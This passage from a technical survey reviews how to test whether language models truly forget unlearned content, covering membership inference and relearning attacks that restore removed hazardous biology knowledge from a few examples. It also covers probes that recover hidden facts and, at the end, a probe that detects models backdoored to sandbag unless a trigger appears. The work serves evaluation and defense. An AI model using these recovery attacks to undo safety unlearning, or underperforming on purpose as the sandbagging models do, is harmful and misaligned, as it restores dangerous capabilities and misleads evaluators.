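An SMI audit takes about four seconds, whereas training a single shadow model takes about 41 minutes. But SMI needs roughly 20 deleted examples per class, so it can't check one person's request to delete one record. The tests also covered only image classifiers. The formula relies on deleted examples lying between members and non-members. When Sun, Wei and colleagues faked unlearning with adversarial examples, the estimated share came out far above its maximum of 100%.

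### Forgetting too much

Unlearning can also raise the loss on a text above what it would be if the model had never seen the text. Models that never saw the odd sentence from the earlier example have an average loss of 3.5 on it. If gradient ascent raises the loss to 5.9, a loss threshold classifies the sentence as a non-member, and the developer counts this as a success. But 5.9 is eight standard deviations above that average, so anyone who knows the normal range can tell that somebody trained the model to avoid the sentence.

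A version of LiRA that needs less compute uses only shadow models trained without the example and tests for unusually high confidence, so it would miss this case. The unlearning versions can catch it because they include models that have unlearned the example, which lets them detect a shift in its score in either direction.

Neither gradient ascent nor NPO aims for the likelihood of a never-seen text, so both can overshoot. Hayes and colleagues found that models unlearn different examples at different speeds. If a developer stops at the same point for all of them, some texts may still be too likely and others too unlikely. They tried a simple way of choosing a stopping point for each example, but it didn't solve the problem. It is unclear how common overshooting is in language models. Naderloui and colleagues showed that deleted and never-seen sequences differ, but not how often the deleted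 ones were less likely.

Even perfect removal may be detectable if the attacker has kept the original model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests an attack that sorts texts into never seen, forgotten and retained. On Pythia-70m and a set of movie-review sentences, its F1 score for the forgotten texts, which combines how many it finds with how often it is right, was 56% after gradient ascent, 60% after NPO and 71% after full retraining. A retrained model has seen neither the forgotten nor the never-seen texts, so if the two groups are otherwise alike, an attacker can't separate them with that model alone. The extra information probably comes from the original model, since a text that was familiar to the original but isn't to the retrained model must have been deleted. If the original model's weights were downloadable, anybody might have a copy.

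### Finding out what was deleted

In these attacks, the attacker already has the text and wants to know whether the model has seen it or had it deleted. But Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that an attacker may be able to discover the deleted subject without being told what it was. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three datasets and three unlearning methods, including NPO. The attacker saw only the model's written answers, and had neither the original model nor the forget set.

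The attack works because unlearned models refuse or profess ignorance when asked about the deleted subject, but answer normally elsewhere. When a model had forgotten one subject, Au and colleagues identified it in every run. They also reconstructed an average of 86–95% of the deleted questions, depending on the dataset, although 32–42% of their reconstructed questions had not been in the forget set. When a model had forgotten two subjects, the attack still ranked both above all others, but it gave the wrong number of forgotten subjects in 10 of 36 runs.

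The question alone can be sensitive. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses to discuss that patient and that treatment together but freely discusses other pairings, the refusal reveals the connection.

The attacker had help, because Au and colleagues gave it the retained questions, which mentioned the forgotten subjects, and it had to choose among only 24 to 223 names. Finding one private person among millions would be much harder, but an employer or relative who already suspects something has only one name to check.

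Hiding an answer is therefore separate from hiding its deletion. On one dataset, NPO left no word overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones, but Au and colleagues still recovered 96% of the deleted questions. Conversely, a retrained model shows no sign of a deletion but may still infer the deleted fact from other documents, as in the Lisbon example. The refusal-trained model in the Canada example hid neither, since its refusals were conspicuous and its yes/no rankings revealed the answers.

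Narrow refusals reveal what was deleted. Making them broader doesn't solve this, because it damages the model's other answers and may still leave a detectable boundary. Au and colleagues suggest aiming for a model whose behavior doesn't let an outsider tell whether a question is about deleted material. For a private person, that would mean responding as the model does to questions about any stranger. One of the three methods, LUNAR, steers the model towards its ordinary "I don't know" state. The attack recovered 78% of the questions deleted with LUNAR, compared with 94% for NPO, but it still identified the subject every time.

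### What a score near chance means for the facts

A membership score near chance after unlearning is informative only if the attack could detect the text beforehand, so developers should check the score from before unlearning too. Attacks on large language models often fail even then. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that attacks on their pretraining data barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because the models had made only a few passes through a huge dataset. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov et al., 2025) used LiRA, a much stronger attack, on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the chance that a random member outscored a random non-member stayed below 70%.

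Even a strong attack tests only for a particular text. Duan and colleagues found that small changes to a training text could make an attack classify it as a non-member, even when its meaning barely changed. If a model learned a woman's birthplace from twenty articles and the developer removes one of them, that article may look unseen while the model names her birthplace as readily as before.

A high score also doesn't show that the model knows the facts. Training may have made a sentence slightly more likely without enabling the model to answer a question about it. If unlearning overshoots, the text is detectable because the model has become so unlikely to write it.

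The most useful result is a per-text attack that detects the text in the original model but fails on the unlearned one, even for the most strongly memorized texts. This is good evidence that an attacker with the same access can't tell whether the text was in the training data, though the tester has to keep a copy of the deleted text to run the attack. The hospital patient needs this assurance, but a developer trying to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon would still have to test for the knowledge itself.

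## Relearning speed as evidence of what remains

A person who can neither recall nor recognize something may still relearn it faster than someone learning it for the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this effect in 1885, and psychologists call the effort spared "savings". Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, traces the measure from Ebbinghaus to later work such as Thomas Nelson's 1978 study of savings for items that people no longer recognized. Relearning speed might similarly reveal knowledge that remains in an unlearned model even when the model fails both recall and recognition tests.

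The natural comparison for an unlearned model is a fresh learner, meaning a model that never trained on the content. If the two models need $n_{\text{unlearned}}$ and $n_{\text{fresh}}$ training steps to reach the same score, then

$$\text{savings}=\frac{n_{\text{fresh}}-n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

Suppose a fresh learner takes 50 steps to answer 90% of the questions correctly and the unlearned model takes 20. The savings are $(50-20)/50$, or 60%. If the fresh learner had needed only 22 steps, the savings would be 9%, even though the unlearned model relearned just as quickly. If the unlearned model had taken 70 steps and the fresh learner 50, the savings would be negative, at −40%.

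Early tests of unlearning often lacked this comparison. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite work going back to 2020 that counted the steps or examples a model needed to relearn forgotten content. They object that, without a reliable baseline, the count could not show whether the content had been hidden or removed.

### Three kinds of training data

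The meaning of a recovery depends on what the tester trains the model on.

| Training data | Can it teach the forgotten answers? | What would be evidence of stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten facts | Yes, always | Faster learning than a fresh learner's |
| Other facts from the same body of knowledge | Only if the facts are related or the questions share clues | A larger improvement on the untrained facts than a fresh learner's |
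| Unrelated text | Hardly | Almost any return of specific facts |

Retraining on the forgotten facts is the only one of these tests whose final score is useless as evidence, because any working model will eventually learn the answers. Retraining on unrelated text can't teach the answers, but it may also do nothing to reverse the suppression, so a failure to recover them is weak evidence that they are gone.

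### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed their test around facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They count such a fact as removed if the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the other answer been true. Formally, the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ share no information:

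$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so they approximated it:

1. Split a set of independent facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
2. Make the model unlearn both parts.
3. Train the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

If the model can answer V again after training on T, the answers must still have been in the weights, since T doesn't contain them. The test works when unlearning has made the model generally withhold a certain kind of fact, and training on T can reverse that tendency.

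Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned included the dates of twentieth-century events and those in a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They then trained the unlearned models on one set of 628 questions (T) and tested them on another set of 157 (V). The unlearned models scored at least 88% as high on V as the original model did after the same training.

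That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, an unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% would score about 57%. It would have regained 32 of the 40 points above the 25% expected from guessing, or 80%. A model that had lost everything would still have a "recovery rate" of 38% from guessing alone. The main finding holds after this correction, since most of the knowledge still came back.

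To check whether T could teach the answers to V, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen them and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%. Some of the excess over 25% probably comes from picking the best of several learning rates and training lengths, so T seems to have taught the model little or nothing about V. This control covers only the birthdays, because nobody had a Llama model that had never learned twentieth-century history. The 88% figure therefore depends on the assumption that those facts are independent too.

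The birthdays were also easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Gradient difference and wrong-answer training both had recovery rates below 35% on them, although RMU's stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are more superficial. Models learn the invented facts in TOFU and similar benchmarks this way, so these benchmarks may make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

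In another experiment, Deeb and Roger tested a model that they knew still contained the facts. They trained only the lower half of its layers on birthdays, then ran unlearning on the upper half while making the model retain other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden facts about some people even when facts about others remain accessible. Deeb and Roger warn that it could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place.

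### Recovery from a handful of examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed far less training data. They fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B that scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 5 examples from the forget set | After 10 examples from the retain set |
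|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO with a retain term | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Feng and colleagues describe the five examples as retain-set data, but Łucki and colleagues' results table lists them as forget-set data. The difference matters little for RMU, because ten retain-set examples restored almost as much.

Ten documents on general biology can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions about hazardous biology, but they might help a model with the test in other ways. The models in *Deep Ignorance* that trained without hazardous biology scored about 40% on these questions, so the first ten points of RMU's recovery could come from general biology and clues in the answer options. The remaining 20 points or so are much harder to explain unless the knowledge was still in the weights.

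Łucki and colleagues scored the models by the probabilities of the answer letters, which can recover even if the underlying knowledge does not. A model may pick the right letter and then write an explanation that contradicts it. Testers should therefore also read what a relearned model writes and compare it with the original model's explanations, which can also contain contradictions.

Proud and Fram avoided this problem by testing a skill. They used RMU on a single layer of Qwen3-8B to reduce its ability to write Perl programs, and measured that ability by running the programs. Five runs cut Perl performance by at least half while keeping damage to other abilities within set limits. After training on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost. Eight examples are too few to teach a programming language from nothing, though the models could still program in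 Python and Bash, and some of that skill may have carried over.

### When a fresh learner improves too

Feng and colleagues showed that training a model on some of TOFU's invented authors can raise its score on others it has never seen. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, and a multiple-choice version of the benchmark with ten questions per author. After they fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 questions, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author should not help it answer questions about another.

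The model may have learned how the benchmark's correct options tend to differ from the wrong ones, or how to answer multiple-choice questions. An unlearned model could improve for either reason, and a tester with no fresh learner to compare it with would mistake the improvement for returning memory.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (September 2026), Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri measured how large this effect can be in image classifiers. They tested whether a model that had forgotten a class of images, such as horses, could recognize it again without being retrained on any images. They generated random feature vectors (the numbers that a classifier's last layer receives), labeled the ones the model was least confident about as the forgotten class, and retrained only the last layer. Before retraining, all four kinds of model averaged below 4% accuracy on real images of the forgotten class.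 The table shows their average accuracy afterwards.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 33% | 47% | 39% |
| Gradient difference (NegGrad+) | 23% | 69% | 31% |
| Scrub | 33% | 75% | 36% |
| Bad Teacher | 96% | 97% | 44% |

The retrained models recognized between a third and a half of the images from a class they had never seen. This can happen because a classifier tends to be unsure about images of a class it doesn't know, so labeling its uncertain regions as "horse" will catch some real horses. The relabeling also lowered the retrained models' accuracy on the other classes by 3–8 percentage points.

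Scrub's 33% on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that the model retained anything, but its 75% on CIFAR-100 is evidence, because the retrained models reached only 47% there. So Dehghani and colleagues report two scores, one for how well the class can be recovered and one for how far this exceeds the retrained model's recovery.

The first score may matter more to a developer worried about misuse. If somebody can restore a dangerous ability with ten examples, the public is little affected by whether the model remembered it or learned it unusually fast. The relevant measure for a person who asked for deletion is how much faster the model relearns the deleted material than a retrained model learns it.

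### Recovering names through sentence structure

Unlearned content may return because the new training data has the same sentence structure, even if it concerns a different subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used gradient ascent, NPO and Scrub to make Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's authors, and then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of training data:

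- other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born;
- questions that ask for a full name in the same format as the forgotten ones, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

Training on name questions about other authors restored more names than training on questions about the same authors, with all three methods. In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the name questions restored names within a few updates, while even long training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing.

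This is surprising because only the first kind of data contains the missing names, so the names recovered with the second kind must have come from the weights. Yoon and colleagues' main results don't include a retrained model for comparison. One is less necessary here than in a multiple-choice test, because the model had to write the full name exactly, and nobody can guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthplace and a date.

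To explain the result, Yoon and colleagues separated each answer into template words, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, such as the name. As unlearning continued, loss rose faster on the template than on the name. The models had mostly stopped producing the sentence that leads to the name. Training on the same sentence about other people restored the template, and the models then produced the name again.

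The study also offers an explanation for an earlier result from BLUR, a 2025 benchmark of relearning, in which text closer in topic to the forgotten content restored more of it. BLUR's sets of on-topic text were often larger, and the models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For knowledge about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about the books.

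Filler text can't teach a model about Harry Potter, but this result is weaker evidence of stored facts than the names are. The score measures word overlap with the original model's answers, so a damaged model can score higher just by writing normal sentences again.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the method couldn't succeed by suppressing one template. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, the names no longer came back. The rewording also reduced the damage to other knowledge. The models' word-overlap score on the retain set was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. A score of 0.10 means the models that had undergone ordinary unlearning could barely answer questions about authors they were meant to remember, so the names had returned in badly damaged models.

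Feng and colleagues compared a model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned from full documents. Both tended to relearn from fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who doesn't know which format the developer used may choose a different one and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

### Models that start from different levels

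An unlearned model may reach 90% accuracy before a fresh learner only because it started higher. If it starts at 40% and the fresh learner at 25%, it has to gain 50 points rather than 65. If unlearning overshot, the model starts below the fresh learner and has more to gain, even if the fact is still stored.

In an October 2026 study, Zhou dealt with this problem by giving versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B different training histories for the same invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One version learned the fact. The control version saw both "Myrorak" and "zoridium", but never together. A third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained each version on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made it partly forget the old ones, and finally taught it the correct fact.

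Zhou measured the log-odds $L$ of the correct answer among eight possible ones. At the chosen checkpoint, the version that had learned the fact was still ahead of the control by about 0.4, which means its odds were roughly 1.5 times as high. Zhou therefore measured each version's gain from its own starting point, $g(u)=L(u)-L(0)$, after $u=1,2,4,8$ and $16$ updates. The savings are the difference between the average gains:

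$$S=\bar g_{\text{learned}}-\bar g_{\text{control}}.$$

The result was 0.177, with a confidence interval above zero in all three repetitions. Previously learned facts therefore gained more, even after Zhou subtracted their head start. The version that had learned a wrong answer gained no more than the control, so practice with the question alone didn't explain the advantage.

Subtraction doesn't fully solve the problem, because the starting level can also affect the speed of learning. For example, a model that is already close to certain has little left to gain. Zhou therefore also used a regression to estimate the savings for facts with no remaining head start, and separately compared the gains of facts that started at similar levels. The estimates stayed positive in every repetition and were mostly larger than 0.177. Both methods need enough facts where the two histories overlap, so neither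 is conclusive on its own.

Zhou also tried to remove the head start by overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate. The gap fell to about 0.09, but only because the model had stopped working. Zhou excluded this attempt because savings in a broken model would be meaningless.

The effect was small in training steps. A fresh learner took about 3.7–4.0 updates to learn a fact, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update relative to the control, or roughly 18%. The study used one small model, and the forgetting came from learning other facts, so deliberate unlearning could leave more savings or less. The study is useful here mainly for its method, which shows how to tell whether faster relearning comes from memory of the fact or from some other head start.

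### Changes that disappear when a model is saved

Developers often train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it with 16-bit ones. In the usual 16-bit format, bf16, a change to a weight of less than about 0.2–0.4% can round back to the old value. In Proud and Fram's example, a weight is about 0.0123, and neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. Ten small training steps might move the weight by 0.00001, and saving the model in bf16 would undo that change unless the learning rate were ten times higher.

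Rounding a model to 16-bit form can make relearning appear to fail. Proud and Fram trained a model that had unlearned Perl on eight examples at a very low learning rate. When they tested it in 16-bit form, 82% of the recovery had disappeared (95% confidence interval 51–107%). At learning rates ten or more times higher, nearly all the measurable recovery survived. Rounding therefore doesn't protect against an attacker, who can choose a higher rate.

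Rounding the weights when saving a model can also undo part of the unlearning. In runs with gradient ascent and SimNPO, correct Perl solutions became less likely during training, but the drop was only one-seventh to one-half as large in the saved copies. A developer who tested only the 32-bit model would overestimate how much the saved copy had forgotten. The saved copies were also run with different arithmetic, so rounding may not explain the whole difference. Testers can avoid the question by running every test on the files that users will receive.

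### Training a model to relearn slowly

Some developers make slow relearning a goal of unlearning. RepNoise, an early example, pushes the hidden states for harmful text towards random noise so that later training has less to build on. Deeb and Roger tested a RepNoise model supplied by its developers. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. If they had tried fewer settings, they might have concluded that the defense worked.

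Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turned the delay into a score. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up how far its error is from the best achievable error at each step, so a higher score means slower relearning. For gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, they prove under idealized assumptions that the score is at most

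$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(L_{\text{unlearned}}-L_{\text{best}}\right).$$

The first factor, the condition number, compares how sharply the loss curves in its steepest and flattest directions. A high condition number slows gradient descent because a step small enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the flat one. The second factor is how far the unlearned model's loss is above the lowest possible loss.

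Tran and Woo raise both factors by applying gradient ascent to the forget set and mixing random noise into the weights. Neither change necessarily removes a fact. A high condition number makes the forget set hard to learn by gradient descent, whatever the model already contains. Tran and Woo also aim to maximize the delay, not to match the learning speed of a retrained model.

Their results show how much the delay depends on the training algorithm. Their method generally slowed relearning in image classifiers trained with gradient descent. They then added it to two existing methods for removing nudity from an image generator, and retrained the generator with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. This time relearning was slightly faster with their method added, with delay scores falling from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507.

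The strongest defense in these studies is minor component unlearning (MCU), from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They found that unlearning mostly changes a model's internal activations along a few dominant directions, those in which the activations vary most. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes in minor directions. MCU removes the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones.

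Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% on their WMDP biology questions before unlearning:

| Method | After unlearning | After training on other forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts, and CIR removes dominant directions from each training update. Most of the resistance on these questions comes from combining the two, since adding MCU to RMU alone barely helped. The best version also kept its general knowledge, scoring 64.5% on MMLU compared with the original model's 65.1%. Sharpness-aware training, which tries to make unlearning less sensitive to small weight changes, helped only inconsistently.

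A score of 26.4% after retraining is about what erasure would produce. But Xiao and colleagues' theory also allows for a long delay. It predicts that $T$ steps of relearning will reverse a share of about

$$1-e^{-c\sigma^2T}$$

of the change in a given direction, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would take a hundred times as many steps to recover. They add an argument that even unlimited relearning could not reliably rebuild the minor directions, because the training signals there tend to cancel out. That would make the change durable against this kind of attack, but the facts might still be accessible through another prompt or edit.

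### What fast and slow relearning can prove

Fast relearning doesn't by itself prove that a model retained the content. A model that never learned the content may be just as fast if it has related knowledge or if the questions share clues, and the unlearned model may look faster only because it started ahead. The evidence is much stronger when a model regains specific, unguessable facts from data that doesn't contain them, as with the names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. One clear case shows that the fact was still in the weights, even if other attempts fail.

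Slow relearning is weaker evidence of erasure, because many other things can cause it. The tester may have used the wrong format, learning rate or algorithm, or rounding may have removed the gains. The unlearned model may also have become worse at learning in general.

Proud and Fram encountered this last problem with PISCES, a method that edits the internal features associated with a concept. Training brought most comparable RMU models up to the threshold for recovery, but not the PISCES models. But when they applied the same edit to randomly chosen features, several of those models also resisted recovery, even though the edits had removed less knowledge. The resistance may therefore come from how PISCES changes the weights, regardless of which features it edits. When taught eight invented facts, the PISCES models learned five and the unedited model learned six, so the PISCES models had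 not lost all ability to learn, though they may have lost some.

A failed recovery is stronger evidence of forgetting when the same training succeeds on a model known to contain the facts. In another experiment, Proud and Fram skipped the relearning test because their training couldn't restore even half of what ordinary RMU had removed, so a failure against the new method would have shown only that the training was weak.

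## Traces of forgotten content in internal states

Unlike a relearning test, a probe checks a model for forgotten content without changing the model. It is applied to the model's hidden states, so it can reveal knowledge that never reaches the output. But it can also mislead, because the tester has to train the probe, which may then learn information that the model doesn't contain.

### How a probe works and what to compare it with

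The simplest kind is a linear probe, which a tester builds in four steps:

1. Collect texts with known labels, such as passages the model has memorized and passages it hasn't.
2. Run each text through the model and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Train a classifier on these vectors. It learns a weight for each number in the vector and estimates
$$P(\text{memorized}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$
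4. Test the classifier on texts left out of its training, and repeat the process at other layers.

Training the probe changes only $w$ and $b$. If the probe does well on new texts, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is enough to tell the two kinds of text apart. That is not yet evidence of memory, since the texts may differ in other ways.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied this problem with Pythia-70M, a small language model that can recite software licenses. A probe trained to separate one memorized license from one paraphrase scored a perfect 1.000 on every model they tried, because it only had to distinguish two strings. They therefore trained the probe on all the license–paraphrase pairs except one and tested it on the remaining pair. They also ran this procedure on two sets of unmemorized paraphrases and subtracted the resulting score from the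 first. At the last layer of Pythia-70M, the difference was large, at $0.992-0.455=0.537$.

Even the corrected figure isn't zero for a model that has learned nothing. With random weights, Pythia-70M had an average difference of 0.188 across its layers, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same texts. The random model's difference came from the early layers and was gone by the last one, so the deeper layers provide better evidence of memory.

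An experiment in the same paper shows what happens without these controls. Rupa and Andy trained eight tiny models, each to recite one secret, such as a number, a name or a date. They then edited the parts of each model that produced the secret. The edit worked in four models, where the secret's probability fell below 2%, but failed in the other four, where it was still between 14% and 99.9%. The probe scored 1.000 on all eight models, whether or not the edit had worked.

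Rupa and Andy warn that the probe is "saturated by construction". Each model holds one secret, so the probe has only one memorized text to learn and can't fail. Its score is the same after a successful edit and a failed one, so it gives no information about the edit and doesn't prove that every secret survived.

Their follow-up with nine secrets in one model is more informative, because the probe could be tested on a secret left out of its training. They trained a clean model on the same prompts with random continuations, so it never memorized anything, and trained the first model to imitate it. The probability of the secrets in the first model fell from at least 98% to about 0.003%, but the probe still scored 0.922 on that model at the best layer, compared with 0.661 on the clean model.

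The unlearned model therefore kept a trace not found in models that never memorized the secrets, even though it was trained to imitate one. But the probe only identified which prompts had once led to a secret, not the secret itself, so the trace is closer to familiarity than to recall.

### Writing the answer from a middle layer

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers themselves could be decoded from an unlearned model's hidden states. They attached a new output layer to each of the model's layers in turn, trained it to produce the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions from that layer's hidden states, and tested it on the other 20%.

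One question from the MUSE news articles asks when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder three layers before the model's last layer produced 2005. Decoders for two other unlearned models also produced 2005, while the models gave other years.

On TOFU, MUSE and the biology part of WMDP, the decoders generally recovered more than appeared in the models' own answers. Most surprisingly, the decoder recovered more hazardous content from the RMU model than from the NPO model, even though the RMU model had lower multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP (31.2% compared with 42.5%).

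Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report the same test on a model retrained without the articles, which makes the size of the leak hard to judge. Such a model still gets a fair score on the MUSE news questions, so a decoder could also score well above zero when no trace of the articles remains.

The decoder can also learn from its training questions. For Llama 2 7B, an output layer has about 131 million weights, so the MUSE decoder could easily memorize the 80 questions it trained on. Only the 20 held-out questions therefore count as evidence. On TOFU, if the researchers split the set by question, the decoder had probably been trained on other facts about most of the authors in its test. In WMDP, the training questions cover the same field as the test questions.

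A useful control would be to train the same decoder on one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, whose training data excluded most of the hazardous biology. Any hazardous content the decoder recovered there would have come from its own training or from general biology.

### Removed and residual knowledge

Neither a probe's accuracy nor a decoder's score measures how much of the original knowledge has gone. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure this directly. Let $Y$ be a label that records whether a question belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be the hidden states for that question before and after unlearning. The information about $Y$ in the original model has two parts:

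$$I(Y;B)=\text{removed}+\text{residual}.$$

The removed part is present only in $B$, and the residual part is present in both $B$ and $U$. To estimate the residual, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on each model's final hidden layer and required the two probes to make matching predictions. They counted whatever the pair could still predict as residual. The estimate is in bits, and one bit is enough to determine a yes/no label.

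These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with the total added:

| Method | Removed | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | – | 0.002 | – |

Every method started from the same original model, so by the equation above the two parts should add up to the same total each time. The totals instead range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so the estimates are rough and only the large differences mean much.

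The near-zero figure for the retrained model is also lower than one might expect. That model was trained on the retained authors but not the forgotten ones, and a probe could use this difference to tell the two groups apart.

Goel and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower bound, because a better pair of probes might find more. A high residual is therefore a reason to reject a claim of forgetting, but a low one isn't enough to accept it. The residual also covers only the label that the probes predict. Gradient ascent's 0.41 bits mean that the hidden states still mark which authors the model was supposed to forget, but they don't show that an author's birthplace is still there.

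### When a retrained model also scores above chance

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) studied image classifiers, which can be retrained many times with little compute. They made a model forget one of ten classes, such as airplanes, and then trained a linear probe on its features using the original labels for all ten. In a model retrained without the forgotten class, the probe identified 45% of that class's images, compared with 10% by chance. Features learned from cars, ships and birds evidently help identify airplanes.

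Yong and colleagues also compared each model's features with those of ten retrained models, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models agree on which images are similar. In a third test, they trained each model on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs, or passes through the training images, until it recognized 90% of new images from that class.

The table covers four of the methods. SSD and Amnesiac aim to change the model's outputs, and POUR-D aims to change its features.

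| Model | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Epochs to relearn the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained | 45% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| Scrub | 46% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 70% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 70% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 75% | 0.09 | Never (0 of 3 runs) |

All four methods reduced the models' own accuracy on the forgotten class to nearly zero. For SSD, POUR-D and Amnesiac, the probe still recovered far more information about that class than it did from a retrained model, so these methods left traces of it behind. A tester who compared the probe's results with chance instead would have concluded that the retrained model also retained traces.

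Scrub passes the probe test, scoring one point above the retrained model. It fails the CKA comparison, with a value well outside the range of 0.78–0.84 found among retrained models. Scrub moved the features for the forgotten class in nearly the same direction as retraining would have, but it moved those for the other classes in the wrong direction.

A low CKA shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but the difference isn't necessarily leftover knowledge. Scrub's model was further from the retrained models than the original model was, and the lowest score in the study, 0.02, came from a method that had wrecked the model. Scrub may have disturbed other things while removing the class. It also forgot less in harder settings, such as with a larger network and 100 classes, where its model still recognized 68% of the images it was meant to forget.

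### A test that finds erasure

The Concealed Information Test is a forensic method for testing whether a suspect knows details of a crime. The examiner shows the suspect the true detail among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this method into the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), which looks for an equivalent response in a model's hidden states.

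The tester shows the model a multiple-choice question and records the hidden state $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. The next step is to find how the states for correct options usually differ from those for distractors. For a set $K$ of questions the model can answer, with $k_q$ options each and the correct one at position $c(q)$, the average difference is

$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,c(q)}-\frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j\neq c(q)}x_{q,j}\right).$$

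For a new question, each option gets the score $r_j=x_{q,j}\cdot w$, and the highest score marks the option the model recognizes. Suppose each state had only two numbers and $w=(2,-1)$. Options at $(1,0)$, $(3,1)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ would score 2, 5, −2 and 1, so the test would pick the second option.

Dingeto first tried the test on models trained to perform below their ability. One was a version of Google's Gemma-2-9b, trained to answer questions from MMLU wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. On questions the model could answer but got wrong because of this training, PIR picked the correct option with an accuracy of 0.85. On questions the model had never been able to answer, the accuracy was 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. PIR also scored 0.93 and 0.90 on two such models trained by other researchers.

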